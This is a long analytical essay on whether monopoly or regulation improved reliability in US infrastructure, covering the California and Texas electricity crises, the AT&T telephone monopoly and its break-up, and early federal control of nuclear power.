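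Comparing California with its neighbours is the best test of what restructuring did. Sweeney notes that the other western states had the same electricity crisis but not a financial one, because long-term contracts protected most of their utilities. Los Angeles and Sacramento, whose city-owned utilities stayed outside the 1996 plan, also had fewer problems. The plan clearly made things worse, but Farmer and colleagues argue that deregulation can't have failed in California because it "was never achieved". People can use that defence for almost any failed reform, but it has some force here because the restructured markets in the East relied much less on last-minute purchases and had no comparable crisis.

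### A market that pays only for energy

Some restructured regions pay plant owners for being available as well as for the power they sell. Texas has no such capacity market, so the owner of a plant that runs only a few days a year has to recover its costs from very high prices on those days. In February 2021 the price cap was $9,000 per megawatt-hour, a few hundred times an ordinary price.

This gives owners a strong reason to prepare for summer heat, which comes every year, but extreme cold is rare. Suppose that protecting a 100-megawatt plant from extreme cold costs $500,000 a year, and that an unprotected plant would produce no power during a 50-hour freeze.

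| What the owner expects | Sales during the freeze | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| A freeze every 10 years, with a price of $9,000 | $45 million | $4.5 million |
| A freeze every 100 years, with a price of $9,000 | $45 million | $450,000 |
| A freeze every 10 years, with a price of $200 because enough other plants keep running | $1 million | $100,000 |

Protection earns far more than it costs in the first case and loses money in the other two. So the incentive can be large, but it depends on the owner's guess about a very rare event and on whether other plants fail. An owner with many plants has less to gain from protecting them all, since keeping them running might end the shortage that makes the price high. Owners also can't sell power from a plant that has no gas, however well protected it is. If too few owners prepare, most of the harm falls on customers, some of whom would have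 paid much more than $9,000 per megawatt-hour to keep their power.

A capacity market doesn't automatically solve this problem. The mid-Atlantic grid had one in January 2014, when a cold spell left 22 percent of its capacity out of service. The grid's operator then introduced larger penalties for plants that took the payment and failed to run.

### February 2021

The main account of the Texas blackout is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a joint inquiry by FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the successor to the council that utilities formed after the 1965 blackout. The report also covers neighbouring regions, where temperatures were similarly low. In some places they fell 40 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit below the normal overnight low.

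The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves about 90 percent of the state's demand. On the evening of February 14, that demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. After midnight, plants failed faster than the operators could replace their output. The operators began cutting off customers at 1:20 a.m., but the grid's frequency, which drops when demand exceeds supply, kept falling. At one point they had nine minutes to prevent another 17,000 megawatts of plants from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid.

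The operators saved the grid by cutting off more customers. At the worst point they were cutting 20,000 megawatts of demand, and the cuts lasted nearly three days. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, almost half of the record winter demand. The operators had difficulty rotating the cuts among neighbourhoods, and some people had no electricity for four days.

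The inquiry cites at least 210 deaths, from causes such as hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. The state health department later counted 246. BuzzFeed News compared total deaths in Texas with the number expected for the time of year and estimated that the storm killed about 700 people (range 426 to 978). The higher figure is plausible, because when someone with heart disease dies, the death certificate often doesn't list cold or a power cut. But an estimate based on total deaths is less certain than a count of individual cases, especially during a pandemic.

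Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, 1,045 generating units broke down, failed to start or had to reduce their output, many of them more than once. Gas-fired units made up 58 percent of these and wind farms 27 percent. Frozen equipment caused 44 percent of the failures and fuel problems another 31 percent. Of the freezing failures, 81 percent happened at temperatures above the minimum the owner had said the unit could withstand.

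Gas wells were freezing too. In Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana, gas production fell to less than half of its January level. Many power stations had gas contracts that didn't guarantee delivery, so they ran short of gas while demand for heating rose. Some of the gas facilities that supplied power stations then lost electricity in the power cuts, which reduced the fuel supply further.

A freeze in February 2011 had already forced grid operators in Texas to cut power to some customers. Afterward, FERC and NERC advised plant owners to protect their equipment from the cold and explained how. Following the advice was voluntary, and ten years later 26 generating units on the Texas grid still had no winter plan.

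### Was the Texas market to blame?

The inquiry did not cover market design, so it didn't address this question directly. But its figures allow a comparison with two neighbouring regions. The Southwest Power Pool covers a strip from Oklahoma to North Dakota. MISO South covers much of Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Both have wholesale markets, but most of their plants belong to utilities that still have local monopolies and regulated prices.

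| | Texas (ERCOT) | Southwest Power Pool | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average generation unavailable | 34,000 MW | 20,000 MW | 14,500 MW |
| As a share of installed capacity | 28% | 21% | 35% |
| Units with no winter plan | 7% | 15% | 4% |
| Most load shed because of the shortage | 20,000 MW | 2,718 MW | 700 MW |

The shares are rough. Much of the capacity in Texas and the Southwest Power Pool is wind, which nobody expects to run at full power in winter, so the comparison understates how badly their other plants did. Still, the regulated utilities don't look much better prepared. The regions differ most in how much load they shed (last row). The total, 23,418 megawatts, was the largest controlled load shedding in US history, and Texas accounted for 85 percent of it.

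The neighbours avoided much of this by importing power. Flows from the East into the Midcontinent system, which includes MISO South, peaked at nearly 13,000 megawatts, and some of that power went on to the Southwest Power Pool. Texas could import only about 1,200 megawatts. Its utilities had kept their grid mostly separate since the 1930s to avoid federal regulation, so the isolation dates from the monopoly era. Stronger connections would have helped a great deal, but even an extra 13,000 megawatts would have left Texas 7,000 short at the worst point, and Texas would have had to compete with its neighbours for that power.

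Texas also had cold-weather blackouts before it had competition. In December 1989, when regulated monopolies still ran the system, operators had to cut off about 1,700 megawatts of customer demand. State officials recommended better preparation then as well, but many plants froze again in 2011.

Defenders of competition sometimes overstate how much the failure of the gas supply helps their case. Gas production was outside the electricity market, so restructuring didn't cause the wells to freeze, and regulated utilities depended on the same wells. But gas producers also compete with each other, and they could have charged enormous prices that week if they had kept their wells running. Their failure to prepare is some evidence that the prospect of high prices in a rare emergency is a poor way to get companies to prepare for it.

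El Paso, in the far west of Texas, is the most favourable case for regulation. It is outside the ERCOT grid, and its power company is a regulated monopoly. After its plants froze in 2011, the company protected them better against the cold and built a new station that could run in much colder weather and burn a second fuel. Few of its customers lost power in 2021, but El Paso was less cold than in 2011 and could draw on the large western grid.

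Severe cold caused many plants and wells to fail at once, but it doesn't explain why they failed at temperatures they were supposed to withstand. The isolation of the Texas grid explains much of the difference between Texas and its neighbours. So many owners could ignore the advice of 2011 because winter standards were not mandatory for either regulated utilities or competing companies. The Texas market probably made matters worse by leaving winter protection to each owner's guess about the next severe freeze. But the comparison with neighbouring regions gives little reason to think regulated monopolies would have prevented the blackout.

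### Costs and prices elsewhere

Two crises are a poor basis for judging restructuring, which has affected many states for more than two decades. Economists have measured its effects on costs and prices much more carefully than its effects on reliability.

Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram's *Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (2007) found that as states moved towards competition, private utilities' power plants cut spending on labour and other non-fuel expenses by about 3 to 5 percent compared with similar plants in states that kept regulation. The savings were 6 to 12 percent compared with publicly owned plants, which faced little of the new pressure. This suggests that regulated utilities had been somewhat wasteful. But non-fuel expenses include maintenance, and the study wasn't designed to show whether any of the cuts left plants less prepared for extreme weather.

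*Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala 2022) studied how grids decide which plants to run. Where markets took over this decision between 1999 and 2012, production costs fell by about 5 percent. Regions traded more power and used expensive plants less when cheaper ones were available. A utility can get these benefits without selling its plants, since many regulated utilities take part in regional wholesale markets.

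Lower costs didn't necessarily mean lower bills. Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal compared utilities in restructured states with similar ones elsewhere and found that generating costs fell modestly but sellers' markups rose by more, so customers paid higher prices. The size of the price increase is disputed. According to Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?*, James Bushnell, one of the economists who measured market power in California, has pointed out that the state had many other reasons for high prices. Outside California, prices in restructured states rose about as much as in states that kept integrated monopolies.

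These studies suggest that competition makes power plants cheaper to run, and that the owners can keep much of the savings unless regulators restrain their market power.

### Since 2021

In June 2021 Texas passed a law requiring power stations and the gas facilities that supply them to prepare for extreme weather or face fines of up to $1 million a day. FERC also approved a national standard, effective from April 2023, that requires generating units to have a cold-weather plan. Neither change limited competition.

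In December 2022, a winter storm forced utilities in the Southeast to cut off more than 5,000 megawatts of demand. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, ordered rolling blackouts for the first time in its history. Duke Energy, a regulated monopoly in the Carolinas, also had to order them. Texas avoided them, and did so again during cold spells in January 2024 and February 2025, even though winter demand passed 80,000 megawatts in 2025. The state's new rules probably helped, as did a large increase in solar power and batteries. But none of these storms kept Texas as cold for as long as the one in 2021, so the new protections haven't been tested as severely.

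Rising prices have done more than blackouts to revive interest in the old system. In the mid-Atlantic market, the payment for keeping a megawatt of capacity available rose from about $29 a day to $270 a day for the year starting in June 2025, largely because planners expected many new data centres. In Pennsylvania's 2025–26 legislative session, PPL backed bills that would let utilities like itself own power stations again. Lawmakers in New Jersey and Maryland discussed similar changes. In May 2025, Ohio instead passed a law to keep its regulated utilities out of power generation.

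Utility ownership might get plants built sooner, because a company with guaranteed customers doesn't have to wait for high market prices. But customers would again bear most of the risk of overbuilding, as they do in Georgia. They also couldn't count on the new plants to run in a freeze unless regulators required it and checked.

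## Did the telephone network need a single owner to be reliable?

On the telephone network, as on the electric grid, one participant's mistake could affect many others. AT&T concluded that a single company should control nearly everything between two people on a call: both telephones, the wires into the buildings, the local exchanges and the long-distance lines between cities. Federal regulators accepted this for decades without asking for much proof. When they asked for it in the 1960s, AT&T could describe many ways outside equipment might damage the network but had very few examples of damage.

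### Two telephones on the wall

Alexander Graham Bell's patents gave AT&T's predecessor a monopoly until 1894. Thousands of new telephone companies then opened, and at their peak they controlled about half of the country's telephones. *The Telephone War* (Mueller, 1989) found that from 1902 to 1910 more than half of the exchanges in cities of over 5,000 people had a competitor in the same city.

The competitors usually refused to connect their networks. In 1914 a Bell customer in Louisville, Kentucky, could call the nearby town of Jeffersontown but not Lanesville, which had only an independent exchange. A business that wanted calls from subscribers on both networks had to pay for two telephones.

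Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, wanted to replace this arrangement with "one system, one policy, universal service". He argued that a telephone becomes more useful as it reaches more people, and that good long-distance calls required common equipment, maintenance and management from end to end. In return, he was willing to accept government regulation. Mueller found that "universal service" first meant putting every telephone user on one connected system under central management. People now use the phrase to mean an affordable telephone in every home.

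Connecting everyone did not strictly require a single owner. Suppose a town has 1,000 telephones, 600 on Bell's exchange and 400 on a rival's. A Bell customer can call 599 others. Either a merger or a cable between the two exchanges would raise that to 999. Some states passed laws requiring telephone companies to connect with each other.

Mandatory connection would have weakened competition, though. While the networks were separate, each company had to reach more people than its rival, so both cut prices and rushed to extend their lines. Mueller credits this race with the fastest spread of telephone service in the world. He also concludes that the monopoly arose because customers wanted to reach everyone, not because one company could supply the service more cheaply, as natural monopoly theory would suggest.

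The government first slowed AT&T's takeover of its rivals and then made it easier. In December 1913 an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, settled an antitrust dispute by promising that the company would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independents use its long-distance lines. This Kingsbury Commitment did not require AT&T to connect its local customers with those of rival local exchanges, so many people still needed two telephones. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which exempted telephone mergers from the antitrust laws if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. The commission approved nearly all of AT&T's purchases.

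The Communications Act of 1934 moved the regulation of interstate calls to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Act required "just and reasonable" charges and practices, and it required companies to get the FCC's permission before building a new interstate line. The Act did not name AT&T as the only supplier, but the FCC generally refused to license a competitor if AT&T could offer an equivalent service.

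### What could a bad telephone do?

AT&T's technical argument had some basis. Telephone lines carried a low voltage, and a badly wired device could put household current on them and injure a repair worker. A device that transmitted too loudly could make other people's conversations harder to hear, because signals leak between wires that run side by side in a cable. The network also used electrical pulses and tones to route calls and bill for them, so a device that produced the wrong ones could send a call to the wrong number or cause the wrong customer to be charged.

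AT&T also worried about divided responsibility. If a call failed, the customer might not know whether the telephone or the line was at fault, and the companies that supplied them could blame each other. AT&T said that makers of outside equipment would also resist network improvements that made their products obsolete.

AT&T therefore banned all outside equipment. The ban appeared in customer contracts as early as 1899 and, from 1913, in AT&T's tariffs, the published prices and conditions that every customer had to accept. It covered anything attached to the telephone "physically, by induction or otherwise", and AT&T could disconnect customers who broke the ban.

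The ban also protected a profitable business. AT&T's local companies bought nearly all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Like an electric company, AT&T earned a regulated return on its equipment, so overcharging itself could raise its profits. Technics History's *The Unraveling, Part 1* gives an example with a 7 percent return. If Western Electric charges a local company $10 million for equipment worth $8 million, the local company is allowed to earn $700,000 a year instead of $560,000. The FCC spent five years investigating whether this was happening and couldn't tell, because no comparable manufacturer existed.

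### A plastic cup and a radio

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear a call. It had been on sale since 1921, and by 1950 about 40,000 were in use, roughly one for every 900 Bell telephones. AT&T told customers to remove it. The small company that made it brought the case by complaining to the FCC in 1948, as Tran explains in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, though popular accounts often say that AT&T sued the company.

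AT&T argued that the Hush-A-Phone cup distorted speech, so anyone in the country who received a call from a user would get a worse call than they had paid for, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*. In December 1955, almost six years after its hearings, the FCC upheld the ban because the cup made speech slightly harder to understand, though it also found that the cup did no physical harm to the network and gave users some privacy.

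An appeals court reversed the decision in November 1956. The judges noted that a caller could produce the same muffled sound with a cupped hand, and that only the two people on the call would notice. They said customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In response, AT&T allowed harmless devices that made no electrical connection but still banned those that did.

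The next case involved a more useful and slightly more worrying device, the Carterfone, which let a person on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. An operator placed an ordinary handset in the device's cradle, and the caller's voice switched on the radio transmitter. Thomas Carter, a Texan, began selling it in 1959 and had sold about 3,500 by 1966, many to people who needed to reach oil rigs and other remote sites. AT&T threatened to disconnect the users.

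The FCC's hearing examiner found that the Carterfone did no significant harm, but still wanted to keep the general ban because he feared that other devices could seriously damage the network. In June 1968 the commissioners rejected that reasoning. Johnson (1968), in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, wrote for the FCC that nobody had shown the risk to be substantial, and that the ban was unlawful because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. Telephone companies could still prohibit devices that caused actual harm, and could set reasonable technical standards for the rest. If the network changed, they could revise the standards, and owners of outdated equipment would have to modify it or stop using it.

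The decision put the burden of proof on AT&T. Previously, an inventor had to persuade AT&T or the FCC that a device was safe, and AT&T had little reason to agree.

### The box between the telephone and the network

AT&T replaced its ban on customers' own equipment with a requirement that they connect it through a protective device that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained. The device blocked harmful signals, so AT&T did not have to inspect its competitors' products.

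Temin's *Did regulation keep pace with technology?* describes the AT&T committee that designed this policy as engineers working in a crisis atmosphere who turned "scraps of data" into scenarios for disaster. They worried, for example, that a call might drop if a device sent a 2,600-hertz tone down the line. This weakness was real, and in the following years hobbyists used the tone to make free calls. But some of them could whistle it, so a rule about equipment could not have kept the tone off the network.

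The committee also had better evidence that it largely ignored. Small independent telephone companies, some with primitive equipment, had been connected to AT&T's network for decades. Military bases had connected their own equipment without protective devices, and television networks had sent signals directly over AT&T's lines. Temin found no evident trouble from any of these connections. But the equipment belonged mostly to large organizations with their own engineers, so its record did not prove that any equipment a household might buy would be equally safe.

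AT&T charged customers for the protective device, which made a competitor's telephone more expensive than its own. Temin thinks the company was trying to avoid passing the cost on to other customers and did not consider how the charge would look in an antitrust case. But a jury found that AT&T had used the device requirement to monopolize the equipment market illegally, according to the 1983 appeals court decision in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*.

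Meanwhile, the FCC had asked outside experts whether the network needed protection. The National Academies (1970), which advise the government on science, said that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. They also said that engineers could specify the possible harms, and the limits needed to prevent them, clearly enough for any competent technician to follow. AT&T was therefore right about the danger, but people outside the company could also guard against it.

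State regulators, who feared that competition would raise local telephone bills, tried to show that customers' own equipment was already causing harm. In April 1973 they published a review of 1,523 cases of trouble with this equipment and concluded that the equipment had made service worse. Five weeks later the FCC replied that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

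The FCC's objection was sound, because AT&T's own telephones broke down too, and a count of failures means little without the failure rate of both kinds of equipment. But customers were supposed to connect their own equipment through AT&T's protective devices at the time, so the comparison couldn't show what would happen without those devices.

One case did reveal a real hazard. In 1974 a company called Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries, without AT&T's protective device. The FCC assumed that four batteries could do no damage, but the machine had a design fault that could cause harm in some circumstances. A small protective circuit inside each machine solved the problem, which suggested that manufacturers could build in the protection themselves.

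In October 1975 the FCC adopted that approach for the whole market. Its rules contained 112 pages of procedures and technical limits. If a manufacturer showed that a product met them, customers could plug it straight into the network. State regulators challenged the rules in court and lost in 1977. The small plastic telephone plug, RJ11, became standard under this system, and the "RJ" stands for "registered jack". In 2000 the FCC let an industry body take over most of the technical standards.

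These rules addressed the safety problem directly, because a published limit on voltage protects repair workers no matter who made the telephone. AT&T's fear of divided responsibility proved partly justified, since customers now sometimes had to work out whether the telephone or the line was broken. But this only inconvenienced the telephone's owner and did not endanger anyone else.

### Long-distance competition and the break-up

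In 1963 a tiny company, Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI), applied to build a chain of radio towers between St. Louis and Chicago and rent the capacity to businesses. AT&T accused it of cream-skimming, or serving only the customers who were cheapest to reach. AT&T charged similar prices everywhere and used long-distance revenue to hold down local bills, so losing its most profitable routes would leave it less money to keep prices down for other customers.

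Temin largely accepts that argument. He notes that AT&T already used microwave radio, and that MCI's costs were lower partly because it built to a lower standard. For example, MCI argued that its rural stations didn't need toilets because technicians could use the fields. But a business that chose a cheaper, less reliable line mostly put its own calls at risk. The more serious problem was how to pay for cheap local service, but an open subsidy could have covered that, as with flights to small towns.

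The FCC approved MCI's application by four votes to three in 1969. By the middle of 1970 it had received almost 2,000 similar applications, and it soon allowed such companies in general. The FCC expected them to threaten only about 3 percent of AT&T's revenue, but MCI went on to compete for ordinary long-distance calls too.

Competitors still needed AT&T's local lines to reach their customers, and they complained that AT&T obstructed them. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. Greene (1987), the judge who oversaw the case, recalls in his opinion in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* that two former heads of the FCC's telephone bureau testified to the agency's weakness. One of them, Bernard Strassburg, said the FCC had relied heavily on AT&T for technical information and had little ability to check what the company told it. This helps explain why the FCC had accepted AT&T's claims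 about harm for so long.

The Defense Department, which depended on AT&T's network, pressed for an end to the lawsuit. The company settled in January 1982, and on January 1, 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of its research arm, Bell Laboratories. The regional firms had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines. The government set up a centre where staff from competing companies coordinated emergency repairs.

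Local service mostly remained a monopoly until Congress opened it to competition in 1996. The break-up therefore tested competition in long-distance service and equipment, and it provides little evidence about competition between local networks.

### The failures of 1990 and 1991

AT&T's service had generally been very good before the break-up, but not uniformly so. In 1969 New York's telephone company, which AT&T owned, underestimated demand so badly that callers waited for dial tones and some exchanges jammed. In 1975 a fire in a Manhattan exchange cut off about 170,000 telephones. AT&T brought in workers and equipment from around the country and restored service in about three weeks. Owning both the network and the factory that made its equipment was an advantage in that kind of emergency.

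The worst failure after the break-up began on January 15, 1990, when a long-distance switch in New York developed a minor fault and reset itself. As it came back into service, its messages to neighbouring switches triggered a software error that made them reset too. The resets spread from switch to switch across the country because AT&T had installed the same software on all 114 of its long-distance switches a month earlier. For about nine hours, roughly half of the calls on AT&T's network failed.

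This failure was much larger because the network used identical equipment everywhere, which Vail had considered an advantage of a single system. Competition gave customers a backup, since those who knew the right code could call through MCI or Sprint.

Separately owned networks could also share a weakness. On June 26, 1991, millions of customers around Washington, D.C. and Los Angeles had trouble making calls. Different regional companies served the two areas, but both had bought equipment from DSC Communications, which had made a small change to its software without repeating its full set of tests. This is the best case for Vail's view, because under the old system Western Electric would probably have supplied the equipment and AT&T would have tested it. But AT&T's own tests had missed the error that caused the 1990 failure.

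Other failures had more ordinary causes. In January 1991 an AT&T crew accidentally cut a cable in New Jersey and disrupted calls to and from New York City. Such cuts had become more serious because a single strand of optical fibre could by then carry more than 30,000 telephone circuits. That September, AT&T staff in Manhattan missed alarms while a switching centre was running on batteries. When the batteries ran down, New York's airports lost many of their air traffic control links. None of these failures began with a customer's telephone.

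In 1992 the FCC began requiring telephone companies to report large outages. Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, analysed the reports from April 1992 to March 1994. He estimated that the network was available more than 99.999 percent of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. The average customer probably lost more than that, because companies did not have to report small outages. Overloads caused 44 percent of the lost service, measured in customer-minutes, and software errors only 2 percent.

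These figures show that a network with several owners could be extremely reliable. We can't tell from them whether the break-up made service more or less reliable, because there is no comparable public record of outages from before 1984. Later trends are also hard to follow, because the FCC made outage reports confidential in 2004, when it extended the reporting rules to mobile networks.

Large failures still happen. In February 2024 a configuration error shut down AT&T's mobile network for at least 12 hours, blocking more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to emergency services. As in 1990, a mistake in one company's system spread across the country. The FCC's investigators blamed inadequate testing and review.

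### Did the monopoly pay for itself in inventions?

Bell Laboratories is the strongest argument for the old system. Its researchers developed the transistor, the solar cell and much of the technology behind mobile telephones, and their work won nine Nobel Prizes. In 1950 it employed about 1 percent of the country's scientists and engineers. AT&T could afford research that might take decades to pay off because its customers could not switch to a competitor. The network also benefited, and according to Technics History, the cost of a mile of long-distance circuit fell by about nine-tenths between 1955 and 1980.

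But a monopolist has less reason to sell an invention that replaces one of its own products. If an old product earns $100 million a year and a new one would earn $120 million, the monopolist gains only $20 million, while a newcomer could gain the full $120 million. Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T*, give the example of an answering machine that Bell Laboratories built in 1934, which AT&T kept secret for fear that people would make fewer calls if they might be recorded. Schnitzer and Watzinger also blame the monopoly for the late arrival of mobile telephones, but this is less convincing because the FCC took more than a decade to decide how to license the radio frequencies.

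An earlier antitrust settlement lets us see what happened when AT&T had to share its inventions. The government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, but the Defense Department objected, and the government and AT&T settled in 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric and, in return, had to stay out of other industries and let almost any company use its existing 7,820 patents for free.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited AT&T's. It compared 4,533 AT&T patents with about 70,000 others of the same age and technical field, with as many citations before 1949. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. In the five years after the terms became known, citations to AT&T's patents rose by 17 percent relative to the others, or about 1,000 citations in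 total. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 percent among large, old companies.

None of this increase came in telecommunications, even though 42 percent of the patents were in that field. In the final version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation, but only in other industries. This is probably because AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and customers still couldn't attach anyone else's equipment, even though anyone could now use AT&T's designs to make it. Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, but it is hard to see why a flaw in the measure would produce an increase everywhere except in the one industry AT&T controlled.

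The 1984 break-up did open that industry. Within two years, the share of equipment that the former AT&T companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92 percent to 58 percent. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patenting in 232 narrow technical fields where AT&T had been active before the lawsuit with patenting in similar fields where it had not. Patent counts in the two groups moved together through the 1970s but diverged after AT&T announced the settlement in 1982.

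| Outcome, 1982–90 | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All patents by US inventors in AT&T's fields | 19% more (likely range 7% to 31%) |
| Patents by AT&T and its former companies | 24% fewer |
| Highly cited patents by AT&T and its former companies | 37% more |
| Number of different technical approaches with new patents, excluding AT&T's | 9% more |

The increase in the first row is about 1,065 patents a year, roughly ten times the number lost at AT&T and its former companies. About 63 percent of it came from firms that already held patents, which suggests that many capable competitors had been waiting for a chance to sell.

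Patents can increase without an increase in invention. A new federal court for patent cases opened in 1982 and may have encouraged companies to file more patents. But it should have affected both telecommunications and the comparison fields, and research spending by other telecommunications firms also rose, from about 4 to 6 percent of sales. Leaving out software and data patents, which the law had recently treated more favourably, still gives an increase of 16 percent. The estimate would be too high if engineers moved into telecommunications from the comparison fields, because this would lower patenting in those fields while raising it in telecommunications.

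The evidence on long-term research is weaker. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that work at Bell Laboratories from 1982 to 1990 led to four Nobel Prizes, but some of that work began before the break-up. In 1996 AT&T put most of the laboratory into a new company, Lucent, which made deep cuts after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s. The patent data end in 1990, too early to show what the country lost when Bell Laboratories shrank. Governments can also pay for basic research without giving one company control of the telephone network.

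## Did government control make early nuclear power safer?

The US government had a monopoly on nuclear power from 1946 to 1954. For the next twenty years, a single federal agency both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. The monopoly was meant to keep bombs and secrets under control, so it provides little evidence about reactor safety compared with the twenty years that followed. During those years, the power companies that bought reactors had customers who couldn't switch suppliers, and little reason to fear a price war. Despite this weak competition, the agency was in a hurry and repeatedly played down safety questions that might have slowed construction.

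### A monopoly over bombs and secrets

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all "fissionable material" in the United States, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies could run these plants under contract.

The Act had a procedure for licensing industrial uses of atomic energy, but no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material. Uranium reactors produce plutonium, which is fissionable, so this ruled out private nuclear power stations.

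The secrecy rules were just as broad, covering the use of fissionable material to generate power as well as the design of weapons, unless the Commission decided that publication was harmless. Someone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Commission could not exchange industrial information with any other country, even an ally, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

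Congress wasn't hostile to competition. The same Act listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims and required the Commission to refuse licences that would foster a private monopoly. Marks, a former general counsel of the Commission, writes in *Public Power and Atomic Power Development* that Congress continued the wartime government monopoly reluctantly, in the interests of safety and security. The Act did contain some safety rules, such as requiring the Commission to take material back from anyone who ignored its health standards. But if accidents had been the only worry, Congress could have had private reactors licensed and inspected, as it did in 1954.

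It is hard to tell whether the monopoly achieved even its main purpose. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but spies had given it much of the design before the Act existed. The monopoly's effect on safety is also hard to judge, because there were no commercial reactors to compare with the government's. State ownership didn't rule out accidents. In 1957 a British government reactor at Windscale burned for days and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. In 1961 an explosion in a small US Army reactor in Idaho killed three operators. Both were military reactors of unusual design, so they aren't a fair test of how governments would have run power stations.

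### Why Congress opened the industry

The United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity in the early 1950s. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000) attributes the change in the law mostly to fear of falling behind other countries. Britain was making quick progress, and a possible Soviet lead was more alarming. Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would drift towards it. President Eisenhower also wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses, especially after the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen device that year.

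Companies told Congress that they could do little while the technical data remained secret. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* gave them wider access to the data and let them own reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel. National security, the main reason for closing the industry in 1946, was also a main reason for opening it. Spreading knowledge was still risky, but Congress now worried more about the United States losing its lead.

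The Commission offered to do research for companies in its own laboratories, pay for some of the companies' own research, and waive for seven years its charges for the use of government fuel. By August 1955, five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, more than the Commission had expected.

Many Democrats in Congress thought this was too slow. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield introduced a bill ordering the Commission to build six pilot plants, each of a different design. Their opponents replied that private industry would build reactors faster. The bill narrowly failed, but it put pressure on the Commission, because Congress might make the government build reactors if private companies didn't do so soon. The two sides disagreed about who should build the reactors, but neither asked the Commission to slow down.

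### One agency with two jobs

The 1954 Act told the Commission to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy and to protect the public from its dangers. The Commission also still had to make nuclear weapons. Willard Libby, another commissioner, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

Officials did care about safety, if only because a bad accident could have destroyed the industry. But Walker argues that they found it easier to assume that engineers would eventually solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors. Success in building reactors was easier to see than success in resolving safety questions, which were matters of judgement.

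The licensing system allowed officials to postpone such questions. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. The construction permit required only "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate without undue risk. This made sense for a new technology, because nobody could have answered every question in advance. But once a company had spent millions of dollars on a plant, officials would find it much harder to refuse the operating licence.

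### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor, later named Fermi 1, on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, designed to make more fuel than it used and to be cooled with liquid sodium. Engineers knew much less about this type than about reactors cooled with ordinary water.

The Commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the plan and concluded that there was not enough information to be confident that the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". The committee also doubted that the companies could answer its questions on their schedule and urged the Commission to do more experiments first.

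The public learned of this almost by accident. At a budget hearing in June, a congressman accused the companies of never intending to build the reactor. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, replied that they would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend, although the Commission had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray revealed the committee's doubts. Michigan's governor asked for the committee's report, and the Commission refused. It offered Congress's atomic energy committee a copy only on condition of secrecy, which the legislators would not accept.

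The Commission granted the permit on August 2 by three to one, with Murray voting against. Its staff were more optimistic than the outside experts because the companies had agreed to carry out tests. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Labour unions challenged the permit in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961.

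In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium, and two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies melted, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). No radiation escaped. Longstreth and colleagues say that the accident did not seriously test the plant's layers of protection, and that the title of a well-known book about it, *We Almost Lost Detroit*, was wrong.

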